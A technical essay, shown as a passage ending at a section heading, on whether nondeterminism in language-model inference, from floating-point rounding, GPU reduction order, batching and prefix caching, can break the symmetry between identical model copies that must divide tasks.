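# Nondeterminism in Language-Model Inference as Accidental Symmetry Breaking Between Identical Copies

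## Why identical copies need something to tell them apart

Language-model inference means running a trained model to produce text. In theory it is a fixed calculation, but in practice the same model often returns different text for the same prompt. Engineers call this nondeterminism and mostly treat it as a nuisance because it makes tests hard to repeat. But it could help several copies of one model that have to divide work among themselves. Copies that behave identically all choose the same task, so something has to make them differ before they can take different tasks. Computer scientists who study distributed systems call that step symmetry breaking.

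In the smallest case, two copies of one model face two tasks, A and B, and each task needs one worker. Both copies receive the same prompt, which describes the tasks and mentions that another copy has the same list. They cannot exchange messages. If the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input text always gives the same output text, both copies choose the same task, say, A. This is a collision, because the copies needed to choose different tasks.

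When the copies try again, each one's input is the old prompt plus a record of one choice and one collision, and the two records are identical. So both switch to B, or both stay on A. Better reasoning doesn't help, because if one copy concludes that the other will probably stay on A and leave B free, the other concludes the same. A rule such as "after a collision, wait a turn" makes both wait. Under any rule, copies with the same history make the same choice, so their histories still match in the next round, and this can continue forever. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in trials with language-model agents, which revised their choices in the same way after each collision and collided again.

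A team of Claude agents that Anthropic ran in parallel had a similar problem. While there were many separate failing tests to fix, each agent picked a different one. But when the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. This happened largely because the kernel build was one giant task, so every agent faced the same obstacle. The example gives a fair idea of how much work a collision can waste, though it isn't clean evidence about identical copies.

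### Angluin's argument

Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, showed that no deterministic program can elect exactly one process as leader in certain symmetric networks of identical processes. The lecture notes *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) give the core of the argument as a short induction. Suppose identical processes in symmetric positions start in the same state and act in step. In the first round they send the same messages, so they receive the same messages and move to the same next state. The same happens in every later round, so when one process declares itself leader, its counterparts do so at the same moment. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, retell the argument for a ring of four processors. Opposite processors are always in the same state, so either two leaders emerge or the program never finishes.

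Dividing two tasks between two identical copies is the same problem as electing a leader. If the copies could reliably take different tasks, whichever one took task A would be the leader. Unlike the two copies, Angluin's processes can communicate, but communication alone doesn't solve the problem because identical processes send identical messages.

The condition that the copies act "in step" matters. In *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, Boldi, Shammah and colleagues consider two processors joined by a single link. If both act at every tick of a common clock, no deterministic program can elect a leader. If only one acts at a time, a program can, because the choice of which goes first already distinguishes them. In Angluin's own model, as *Revisiting the Role of Coverings in Anonymous Networks* (2021) points out, an interaction between two neighbours also broke the symmetry between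 them. Boldi and colleagues call that model unorthodox but add that her proof works for all reasonable models of parallel computation. Copies of a language model act in step when each commits to a task before it can see any trace of what the other did.

### Labels, observations and coins

The most direct remedy is to give each copy a label. One copy's prompt contains the number 1, the other's contains the number 2, and both contain the rule that copy 1 takes task A and copy 2 takes task B. Itai and Rodeh note that leader election becomes easier once every processor has a unique name, because the one with the highest name can lead. The label needs a rule that connects it to the work. In the trials by Yuan and colleagues, the titles Leader and Follower alone did not separate the agents, because neither title determined which targets belonged to which agent. Boldi and colleagues concede that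 assigning identifiers is arguably simple in practice and takes few bits. They study systems without identifiers because identifiers can get lost or corrupted, and because it is unclear how processes could hand them out without a central party.

Copies can also differ in what they observe. If one starts a minute early and marks task A as taken, the other receives a different input and can act on it. Anthropic's agents also received different inputs from their test program, which had a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample between runs, but the sample varied across machines. This was designed to cover all the files while letting each agent spot its own regressions, but agents that run different tests also see different failures.

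That leaves private randomness, meaning random bits that each copy draws independently, so that two copies can receive different ones. Suppose each copy in the example tosses its own fair coin, taking A on heads and B on tails. They collide with probability 1/2. If they toss again after every collision, they need two rounds on average, and the chance that they collide in all of the first ten is 1 in 1,024. Changing the odds cannot improve on this, because both copies run the same model and so choose A with the same probability p. They collide with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is smallest at p = 1/2. Yuan and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, with K tasks to choose from, two such copies collide with probability at least 1/K on any one try.

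Itai and Rodeh use the same idea to elect a leader in a ring of any known size. Each of the *a* processors still competing becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. A sole candidate wins. If there are several, only they go on to the next phase, and if there are none, all *a* try again. The average number of phases hardly depends on how many processors compete. It is two for two processors and approaches about 2.44 as the ring grows. Coin flips cannot guarantee success by a deadline, however. As *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* explains, such a guarantee would have to hold even if all the processors' coins fell alike every time, and Angluin's argument rules out electing a leader in that case.

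Randomness can tell identical copies apart only if each copy has its own private random bits. With shared randomness, every copy receives the same bits, so copies with otherwise identical inputs still make identical choices, no matter how unpredictable the bits are to an outsider.

In groups between these extremes, some copies share a source of random bits and others do not. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker, 2021) shows that when all the processes can read a common board, they can eventually elect a leader if and only if at least one source feeds a single process. Four processes that draw in pairs from two sources never succeed, because each process has the same bits, and therefore the same state, as its partner. If a fifth process joins with its own source, the group can elect it. Dividing work is more demanding, because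 any two copies that share a source will keep choosing the same task, even if every other copy has private bits.

Independence of this kind can fail without anyone noticing. Computers usually get their random numbers from deterministic programs, and two copies of such a program that start from the same state produce the same numbers. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same random keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. In another survey, about 1 in 172 online security certificates using RSA encryption had a key that shared a factor with another certificate's key, which is enough to break both keys. The makers of these devices presumably thought that each one generated its own random numbers.

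### How a server runs a language model

Whether copies of a language model are deterministic in Angluin's sense depends on the system that runs them. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the model over its input, called a forward pass, produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A separate piece of software, the sampler, uses the logits to pick one token. The server appends that token to the text, and the loop starts again. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes this loop in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The loop runs until the model emits an end-of-text token, the text reaches a length limit, or another stop condition is met.

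The sampler usually draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature T, a token i with logit zᵢ has probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, with logits 2 and 1. At T = 1 the leader has a probability of about 73%, and at T = 0.5 about 88%. As T falls towards zero the leader's share goes to 100%. The formula breaks down at zero itself, so there the sampler just takes the highest-scoring token. This is greedy decoding, and it uses no random numbers at all. The documentation of vLLM defines a temperature of zero in this way and gives 1.0 as the default. A user can also supply a sampler seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws, but vLLM sets none for a request by default.

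*An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) describes the two phases of a request's forward passes, prefill and decode. In prefill, the server processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. For each token, every layer of the model computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the attention operation uses when the model processes later tokens. The server stores these vectors in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In decode, the server produces the output one token at a time. Each decode step runs the model on only the newest token, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and reads the whole cache to determine the next token.

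A decode step does little arithmetic for each request but still has to fetch the model's weights from memory, so servers put many requests through the same forward pass and fetch the weights once for all of them. The tokens that go through together form a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual policy, continuous batching, in which a request leaves the batch as soon as it finishes and a waiting one can take its place immediately. A copy that writes 300 tokens therefore goes through roughly 300 batches and may be grouped with different requests in many of them. Because requests share a pass, two copies of a model may be two requests in one batch. They may also run on separate processors that each hold the full set of weights.

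Two runs of one request can differ in how the server processes the prompt, as well as in the other requests in the batch. The server may cut a long prompt into chunks at points that depend on how much room the current pass has. It may also skip part of the prefill if the opening of the prompt is already cached from an earlier request. *Vosti* (2026), a specification and implementation of deterministic inference, holds that scheduling choices like these should affect speed but not the model's results.

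On ordinary servers, load can affect a model's output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how commercial services return different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, where the sampler draws nothing at random. The server's load, which the user can't control, changes the batch size, and this slightly changes the arithmetic. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) also describes the same model giving different outputs for one prompt on the same hardware with the same settings. Zhao and colleagues add that fixing the random seed does not prevent this.

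So Angluin's argument does not apply directly to copies of a language model on a busy server, because it assumes that the same prompt guarantees the same output, and that assumption fails there by accident. The two copies in the example might take different tasks even though nobody gave them labels or coins. But variation from run to run does not necessarily give each copy private randomness. Two copies in the same batch can remain identical if the kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on the processor, treat every position in the batch the same way. Copies can also start to differ only after both have committed to task A, which is too late to help. Do rounding, batching and sampling supply private randomness, and can identical copies rely on it to divide their work?

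## How rounding makes the order of addition matter

Rounding can make two copies differ only if the computer rounds differently for each. Most numbers in a language model are in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a limited number of digits. In a decimal version with three digits, 2,750 is 2.75 × 10³ and fits exactly, but 2,753 has one digit too many and becomes 2,750. The computer rounds in the same way after every addition whose exact result has too many digits for the format.

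BF16 has the same exponent range as FP32 but far fewer significant bits. FP16 has a few more significant bits than BF16 but a smaller range.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 |

With three decimal digits, the sum of 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 depends on where the addition starts:

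- From the left, 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding the second 0.004 gives 1.004 again, which rounds to 1.00.
- With the small numbers first, 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008, which needs no rounding. Then 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

The exact total is 1.008. In the first order, each small number is lost to rounding when it is added on its own, but in the second, the small numbers are added together first and their sum is large enough to change the rounded total. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative: (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). The result depends on which partial sums the computer forms and rounds, not on the order of the two numbers within a single addition.

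In BF16, 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 add up to 1.0078 if you add the two small numbers first and to 1 otherwise (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). FP32 gives the same total for these numbers in both orders, but its totals for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 differ in the last bits depending on the order. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that cancel to zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

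The sums in a language model are much longer. In an 8-billion-parameter model, one output of a matrix multiplication can be the sum of 14,336 products. GPUs usually keep the running total in FP32 and round it to BF16 when they store it. This rounding removes most small differences but magnifies a few. For example, 1.0039061 rounds to 1, while 1.0039064 rounds to about 1.0078, so a difference of 0.0000003 grows to about 0.0078.

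### How a GPU adds up a long sum

A GPU has many cores, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. An A100 has 108 of them, and each runs many threads at once. A kernel has to divide its additions among these threads, and how it divides them determines the reduction order.

The simplest arrangement gives each core a whole row, which is the vector of numbers for one token. Normalization, which rescales each such vector, often works this way. Even then, the core doesn't add from left to right. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how each thread adds the values it holds, the 32 threads of a group called a warp combine their totals, and the warps then combine theirs. The number of threads, the number of warps and the number of values per thread determine the shape of the resulting tree of partial sums.

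When there are fewer rows than cores, a kernel may split each row among several cores so that none sit idle. Thinking Machines' example splits 100 numbers into five groups of 20, then adds the five totals in a separate final step. The way the numbers are grouped and the order in which the totals are added determine the result. NVIDIA uses a two-step sum of this kind by default in CUB, its library of basic GPU routines, where a second kernel adds the totals from the first.

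Matrix multiplication has the same problem on a larger scale. A kernel normally divides the output into tiles and has one core compute every sum in a tile. But an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy the GPU. Split-K, named after K, the length of each sum, solves this by cutting every sum into parts, giving the parts to different cores and then merging the results. The order of addition then depends on where Split-K cuts the sums and how it merges the parts. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that dividing the same sums into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts produced five different outputs for each of six matrix shapes.

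These cuts are regular enough to detect from outside. Yang and colleagues tested cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, with a sum of 576 terms, all zero except three. They put a tiny number at the start and moved an adjacent pair, a large number and its negative, along the row. While the pair was in the same part of the sum as the tiny number, the tiny number was lost to rounding and the result was zero. Once the pair reached position 192, it cancelled within a different part, and the result was the tiny number. The result was zero again when the pair straddled position 384, the next boundary. This pattern showed that the library had cut the sum into three parts of 192 terms.

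Most of the multiplying happens in tensor cores, circuits that process a small tile of each matrix in one instruction. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that the BF16 circuit on an A100 adds eight products to the running total at a time, and that one instruction chains two such steps. The hardware fixes this grouping, but the software chooses the instruction. A kernel for a very small batch may use a smaller instruction or skip the tensor cores, and either choice can change the order of addition. Yang and colleagues point out that the size of the output tile doesn't change the order by itself, because each output keeps its own running total however the kernel assigns outputs to threads.

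In attention, the length of the sum depends on the length of the text. For each new token, the model scores all the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights and computes a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' value vectors. Kernels do this in blocks. If a later block contains a higher score than any before it, the kernel rescales everything it has added so far, so the block boundaries also affect the rounding of multiplications. During decode, each request has only one new token, which leaves little to do in parallel, so split-KV divides the stored keys and values among cores. With 1,000 earlier tokens and four cores, each core gets 250. The length of the text and the number of splits determine the order of addition, and the number of splits can vary with server load.

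A model too large for one GPU can be split across several using tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that some layers divide their outputs among the GPUs, so each output is still a sum on one GPU. Other layers divide the sums, and the GPUs then add their partial totals in a step called all-reduce. The number of GPUs determines how many partial totals there are, and the communication library determines how they are combined. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that in NVIDIA's library, NCCL, the method depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and the layout of the network.

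In all these methods, the program and the shape of its input can determine the order completely. With atomic adds, however, several threads or cores add their results directly to one shared total. The hardware guarantees that no result is lost, but not that the results arrive in a particular order. The order depends on factors like memory traffic, the state of the caches and the chip's clock speed, which all vary from run to run.

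### Do racing threads cause the differences?

A common explanation for varying model output is that threads finish in an unpredictable order, so the GPU adds their results in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues give a version of this explanation in which thread scheduling determines the order of the terms.

Atomic adds can make a kernel's results vary from run to run. Cooper and colleagues ran a Split-K kernel that merged its partial sums with atomic adds 50 times for each of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU. In 15 of them, all 50 results were different. When the kernel merged the same partial sums in a fixed order, every run gave the same result.

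But ordinary inference rarely uses atomic adds. In September 2025 Thinking Machines multiplied the same two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices of BF16 numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got bitwise identical results every time. The order in which the threads finished presumably varied, but it didn't affect the order in which their results were added. Thinking Machines also reports that an ordinary forward pass normally contains no atomic adds. There are usually enough rows to keep the cores busy without splitting a sum, and where a kernel does split one, merging the parts in order takes little extra time. In Cooper and colleagues' test the ordered merge was slightly faster than the atomic one.

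Zhang and colleagues list Split-K as a source of nondeterminism because, they write, thread scheduling affects how its parts combine. That is true of the atomic version, but NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* manual (2026) specifies that the company's own Split-K routines sum the parts deterministically.

Repeating one multiplication can't show whether a whole model gives the same results each time, but Cankaya's tests come close. He ran several families of models on unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common inference library, without turning on any determinism settings. With the hardware, software, inputs and batch size fixed, repeated runs of prefill and decode gave bitwise identical results, except for some models with weights compressed to integers. The tests included runs with contexts of about 120,000 tokens on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of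 their parts.

Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces each of the GPU's rounding steps. On the attention block of a small Qwen model with 4,000 tokens of input, it matched the GPU on all 71 million intermediate numbers. Such a match would be very unlikely if thread timing affected the sums.

A forward pass of this kind is run-to-run deterministic, meaning that exactly the same full input, including every other request in the batch, gives the same bits every time. Thread timing therefore can't be a source of private randomness for two copies whose requests pass through identical batches on the same type of GPU.

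There are exceptions. Cankaya traced the compressed models' varying results to kernels that convert integer weights back to floating point and add with atomics. Qwen 3 8B, compressed with GPTQ, gave different results from run to run with one such kernel and identical results with another kernel. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a much larger model, also varied. These atomic adds could supply private randomness even to two copies in one batch, because the additions for each copy's numbers race separately. But an operator relying on this would have to know which kernel the server uses, and a software update might replace it.

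A run can also differ because the software picks another kernel. NVIDIA guarantees repeatable results from cuBLAS only with the same library version, GPU architecture and number of cores. The guarantee doesn't apply when several streams of work run on the GPU at once, because the library may then choose different internal implementations. Autotuning, in which software times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, can have a similar effect. When Cooper and colleagues repeated an autotuning search on the same A100, it selected a different version for one of nine matrix shapes because two versions were almost equally fast. So a server that tunes its kernels at startup might add numbers in a different order after a restart, although it would then keep to that order.

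### Different GPUs, and different numbers of them

Copies on different types of GPU can get different bits from the same calculation, partly because kernels adapt to the number of cores. For one matrix shape, a standard rule for filling the GPU made Cooper and colleagues' kernel split each sum into 2 parts on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100.

The circuits also differ between chips. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites experiments showing that three generations of NVIDIA tensor cores, in the V100, A100 and H100, accumulate with 24, 25 and 26 bits respectively. *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs how tensor cores of the A100's generation line up numbers of different sizes before adding them, and finds that they cut off the surplus digits instead of rounding. NVIDIA's GPUs also approximate functions such as the exponential with lookup tables that vary by chip. Rhyner and colleagues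 note that hardware from different manufacturers rounds the intermediate results of low-precision matrix products differently, so even the same order of addition can give different bits.

These small differences often change the generated text. Cooper and colleagues gave three models the same mathematics and science problems on an A100, an L40S and an H100, with greedy decoding in BF16. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 31% and 100% of the problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. Batch variation may explain some of this, since repeated runs on one GPU differed in up to 25% of comparisons, but the hardware evidently matters a lot. The researchers also had to remove a difference unrelated to arithmetic, because one Llama model's prompt template inserts the current date, which gave runs on different days different inputs.

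The number of GPUs matters when they split each sum between them. Zhang and colleagues ran the same competition problems with tensor parallelism over 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs and got different outputs in all four set-ups. If each GPU instead holds complete layers and passes its results to the next, no sum is split between GPUs. Cankaya spread a Mistral model over 1, 2 and 4 GPUs in this way, and the outputs stayed the same.

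If one copy runs on an A100 and the other on an H100, the hardware difference acts more like a fixed label than a coin flip. Each machine will repeat its own result as long as the inputs and batches stay the same, so if both copies choose task A, rerunning them unchanged will produce the same collision. With a changed prompt, such as one that records the collision, the hardware difference may lead the copies to different choices, but nothing makes those choices independent. Copies on two GPUs of the same model lack even this difference. Cankaya compared A100 cards from two cloud providers, and their outputs were identical to the last bit.

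## How the other requests on a server change a copy's result

Even on identical GPUs, two copies can get different bits, because the other requests in the batch come from other users and change from one pass to the next. As Gond and colleagues explain, these requests affect a copy's result only by changing how the kernels group the additions. Their data never enters the copy's sums.

Thinking Machines demonstrates the effect by multiplying a row of numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The row's result should be the same both times, but the two results differ by as much as 1,669. The gap is this large because the inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000, so a single product can reach a million. Differences in a language model are far smaller. Running the script again gives the same two results.

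Whole models behave the same way. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) ran a small Qwen model over fixed texts and recorded its top-scoring next token at 32,640 positions. Running each text alone a second time changed none of these tokens, but running the same texts in batches of 32 changed 62 of them.

Zhao and colleagues explain the cause with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on two cores. If the batch has only one row, the kernel splits it so that both cores have work. One core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel adds the two totals. If the batch has four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds from left to right. The first row's sum is therefore

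(a + b) + (c + d) in a batch of one, and

((a + b) + c) + d in a batch of four.

Suppose again that the core uses three-digit decimals, with a = 1.00 and b, c and d each 0.004. In the batch of one, a + b rounds to 1.00, c + d is 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. In the batch of four, the core adds each 0.004 one at a time and rounding removes it, so the total is 1.00. The other three rows could contain anything, because only their number matters.

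### One request's path through the server

Suppose a copy's prompt of 1,000 tokens reaches a server already generating text for 30 other users. Many servers process prompt tokens and newly generated tokens in the same pass, stacked as the rows of one matrix. If the server processes the whole prompt in one pass, the matrix has 1,030 rows. If it limits each pass to 512 tokens, the first pass has room for only 482 of the prompt's tokens. The tiles and splits used by the kernels for normalization and matrix multiplication depend on the number of rows, so the bits computed for a prompt token can depend on how many other users are active.

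Cutting a prompt into chunks can also change the sums in attention. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens already in the key-value cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it uses three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, rather than the four it would use if all 128 had arrived together. One of vLLM's attention kernels worked this way in 2025.

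After prefill, the copy and every other active request each add one row to each pass. Under continuous batching, the copy's 50th token may come from a batch of 31 and its 60th from a batch of 20. Padding removes some of this variation. To save time, servers record the sequence of kernels for certain batch sizes and replay the recording, padding smaller batches with dummy tokens. In Zhao and colleagues' example, 31 tokens run as 32. Adding or removing one request therefore often leaves the shape unchanged, unless the batch then exceeds the recorded size.

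Attention is less predictable, because the length of the companions' texts can matter as well as their number. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, studied kernels written by AI agents and found that 19 of the 83 to which batching applies gave batch-dependent results. In one attention kernel, the number of splits depends on the batch size and on the average number of cache pages per request. Putting numbers into the printed code gives the following:

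- With four requests averaging 40 pages, the kernel cuts each request's stored text into 17 parts.
- With eight requests averaging 40 pages, it cuts each into 9 parts.
- With eight requests averaging 20 pages, it cuts each into 5 parts.

A copy whose own text is the same in all three cases gets three different reduction orders.

These small differences can have a larger effect in a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) points out that a tiny numerical difference can change which experts are selected. The token then passes through different weights, which changes the computation much more than a rounding error does.

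There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Zhao and colleagues generated text with ordinary kernels, checked it in windows of 64 tokens against a rerun at a fixed shape, and discarded whatever failed the check. They discarded 45% of the tokens from a mixture-of-experts Qwen model, compared with 24% from a similarly sized Qwen model without experts. They consider switched experts a plausible explanation. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, also found two mixture-of-experts models at least as sensitive to batching as two models without experts, but the models differed in other ways and Verma did not record which experts processed each token.

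### What the server has cached

Requests that the server has already processed can also change a copy's result. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes how vLLM divides a prompt into blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and reuses the stored keys and values of any opening blocks it has already processed. If every full block of the 1,000-token prompt is in the cache, the server computes only the last 8 tokens, and the prefill shrinks from 1,000 rows to 8. This is normal for agents, which resend their whole growing transcript at every step. *TraceLab* (2026) reports that about 96% of the prompt tokens in Claude and Codex coding sessions came from the prefix cache.

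In tests, this reuse has changed what models write, although according to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* it "won't change model outputs". *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested models on 80 multi-turn tool-use tasks, with greedy decoding and only one request on the server at a time. With prefix reuse off, a second run matched the first exactly in all ten configurations, down to the log-probability of each of 277,280 tokens. Turning reuse on changed the agent's course in 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the configuration. Verma also found that turning on the cache changed the text for 30% to 52% of prompts, across three models.

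The same experiments show that this variation comes from the server's history, not chance. A fresh server sent the same requests in the same order reproduced every token. But when the researchers repeated the tasks on a server that still held cached text from the first run, between 9% and 78% of the tasks went differently. In one configuration of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, most of the variation came from a second cache that stores whole conversations. Turning that cache off reduced the number of tasks that changed between runs from 31 of 80 to one.

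### How often the bits change

*Vosti* measures these effects separately. It tests the default modes of vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program, on one H200 GPU with two small models in BF16. Each comparison computes the logits for the same next token in two ways and checks whether they all match bit for bit.

The batching test ran 32 prompts alone and in batches of 2, 4 and 8, in different orders. The chunking test cut 18 prompts into chunks of between 64 and 1,024 tokens and compared them with uncut runs. The third test had the engine write a response token by token, then fed the same text to a fresh engine as a prompt. The last test compared prompts that reused cached text with prompts that started with no cached text.

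| Engine and model | Batching | Chunking | Decode or prefill | Cached or cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 (60%) | 49 of 90 (54%) | 53 of 384 (14%) | 3 of 14 |
| SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B | 156 of 296 (53%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | 59 of 384 (15%) | 4 of 14 |
| vLLM, Gemma 3 4B | 70 of 296 (24%) | 0 of 90 (0%) | 5 of 384 (1%) | 3 of 14 |
| SGLang, Gemma 3 4B | 81 of 296 (27%) | 42 of 90 (47%) | 5 of 384 (1%) | 2 of 14 |

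The table counts a comparison as a match only if every bit of the logits is the same, and most mismatches leave the top token unchanged. With Llama, more than half of the changes in batching had no effect on the logits, so two copies in different batches can easily get the same bits. With Gemma, about three quarters of the changes had an effect. The researchers traced some of Gemma's mismatches to an attention kernel that uses a certain mask or not depending on the length of the longest text in the batch. Whether it uses the mask also changes the kernel's tiling, so one long request can alter the result for every request in the batch.

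The third test matters for agents that work over many turns. While an agent's earlier output stays in the cache, the server reads the keys and values it stored during decode. If the server has evicted them, it recomputes them by prefill. The two methods gave the same logits in at most 15% of comparisons. *TraceLab* includes a session in which ten minutes without human input led to a cache miss and a large new prefill.

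### Batch invariance and position invariance

These changes can separate two copies only if they affect the copies differently. Zhao and colleagues define two properties that help determine whether they do. Let F be a kernel, and let X = (x₁, …, xₙ) be a batch of n rows. For attention, each row also includes the request's own stored keys and values.

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result in any batch and at any place in it:

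if xᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ, for all batch sizes n and m and all positions i and j.

A kernel is position-invariant if reordering the rows of a batch only reorders the results:

Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X), for every permutation P of the n rows.

Batch invariance implies position invariance, but not the other way round. The four-number kernel above is position-invariant, because it treats all the rows of a batch alike, but not batch-invariant, because it treats a row differently in a batch of one and a batch of four. Bao and colleagues define batch invariance in the same broad way, covering the batch's size, its contents and the request's position in it.

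Zhao et al. and Gond et al. both list the properties of common kernels, and their lists agree where they overlap. Thinking Machines adds stream-k, a way of multiplying matrices that splits the sums at different points for different parts of the output.

| Kernel | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, softmax, RMSNorm (a common normalization) | No | Yes |
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | No | Yes |
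| Stream-k matrix multiplication | No | No |
| FlashAttention without Split-KV | Yes | Yes |
| FlashAttention with Split-KV | No | No |
| All-reduce in a fixed tree | Yes | Yes |
| All-reduce in a ring | No | No |

### Why copies in one batch stay identical

Zhao and colleagues use position invariance to compare one request across two runs. Their definition also has a consequence for two identical requests in one run, though this is an inference from the definition and not a result they report.

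Suppose that rows i and j of a batch X hold the same request, and let P be the permutation that swaps them. Swapping two equal rows changes nothing, so PX = X. If F is position-invariant, then

F(X) = F(PX) = P F(X).

Row i of P F(X) is row j of F(X), so F(X)ᵢ = F(X)ⱼ and the two copies get the same result, bit for bit. This also requires F to be run-to-run deterministic.

The rest of the argument is an induction like Angluin's. Suppose the server prefills both copies' prompts in the same passes and splits them at the same points. In the first layer, each row of copy 1 then equals a matching row of copy 2, and P can swap all these pairs at once. The first kernel therefore gives equal results for the two rows in each pair. Those results are the inputs to the next kernel, so the same argument applies to each kernel in turn, up to the logits.

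With greedy decoding, both copies then choose the same token. A tie for the top token doesn't separate them, because SGLang's sampler, for example, always takes the first of the tied tokens. The copies' histories and caches are still equal at the next step, so as long as they share every batch, they keep choosing the same tokens and finish at the same step.

This holds however much the batch changes while the copies run. If ten other requests leave the batch, the reduction order may change, but it changes for both copies. In the two-task example, both copies might choose A when the server is quiet and B when it is busy. The choice looks random to someone watching only one copy, but the changing load acts as shared randomness, so it can't stop both copies from choosing the same task.

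Zhao and colleagues' comparison across runs also requires that a request's result not depend on the values in the other requests' rows. Comparing copies within one batch doesn't require this. For example, if a kernel subtracted the largest number in the batch from every row, the other requests would change both copies' results by the same amount.

One of Verma's experiments comes close to testing this. Verma ran a single prompt alone and in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, with greedy decoding. In the first set of runs, the output from the batch of 8 first differed from the solo run at token 58, while the two larger batches matched it. Repeated runs with that model did not reproduce the difference. Verma compared each batch with the solo run, so the results don't show whether the eight copies agreed with one another, as the derivation predicts.

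### What can separate copies in one batch

Some common kernels, such as ring all-reduce, are not position-invariant. In its simplest form, ring all-reduce divides the data into as many pieces as there are GPUs, and the running total for each piece starts at a different GPU and travels around the ring. Suppose three GPUs hold the partial totals 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. In three-digit arithmetic, the sum is 1.00 if it starts at the first GPU and 1.01 if it starts at the second. Two copies whose rows fall into different pieces can therefore get different bits. With two GPUs the order can't matter, because there is only one addition.

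Split-KV can give identical copies different results if the kernel places its cuts differently for different requests. But the kernel that Bao and colleagues print uses one number of splits for the whole batch, so two copies with texts of equal length would get the same cuts. Stream-k can do this to copies whose rows fall into different tiles of the output, and the atomic adds in some compressed models can do it to any two copies.

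In some mixture-of-experts models, a token's position in the batch can determine whether an expert processes it. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) describes a limit on how many tokens each expert accepts, set at a multiple of the average load. Under one rule for enforcing it, a full expert drops the tokens that come later in the batch. If the limit is 12 and two identical copies supply the 12th and 13th tokens sent to an expert, the expert processes the first and drops the second. This doesn't involve rounding, and the copies' results could differ by much more than the last bit.

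The prefix cache can cause differences even between copies that arrive together. vLLM adds a full block to its cache as soon as it allocates the block, so that other requests in the same batch can reuse it. The first copy may then compute all 1,000 tokens of the prompt, while the second reuses 992 and computes only the last 8. Those 8 tokens still go through the same matrix multiplications in both copies, but attention handles 1,000 new tokens for the first copy and 8 new tokens after 992 cached ones for the second. Any resulting difference in the keys and values of the last 8 tokens stays in the second copy's cache, so it can affect every later token even if the copies share all their later batches.

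Apart from the atomic adds, all these exceptions depend on a copy's position in the batch. If the same requests arrive in the same order, the same copy gets the same bits again. A position is therefore more like a label than a coin flip, but neither copy has information about its position, and no rule links positions to tasks.

### How copies end up in different batches
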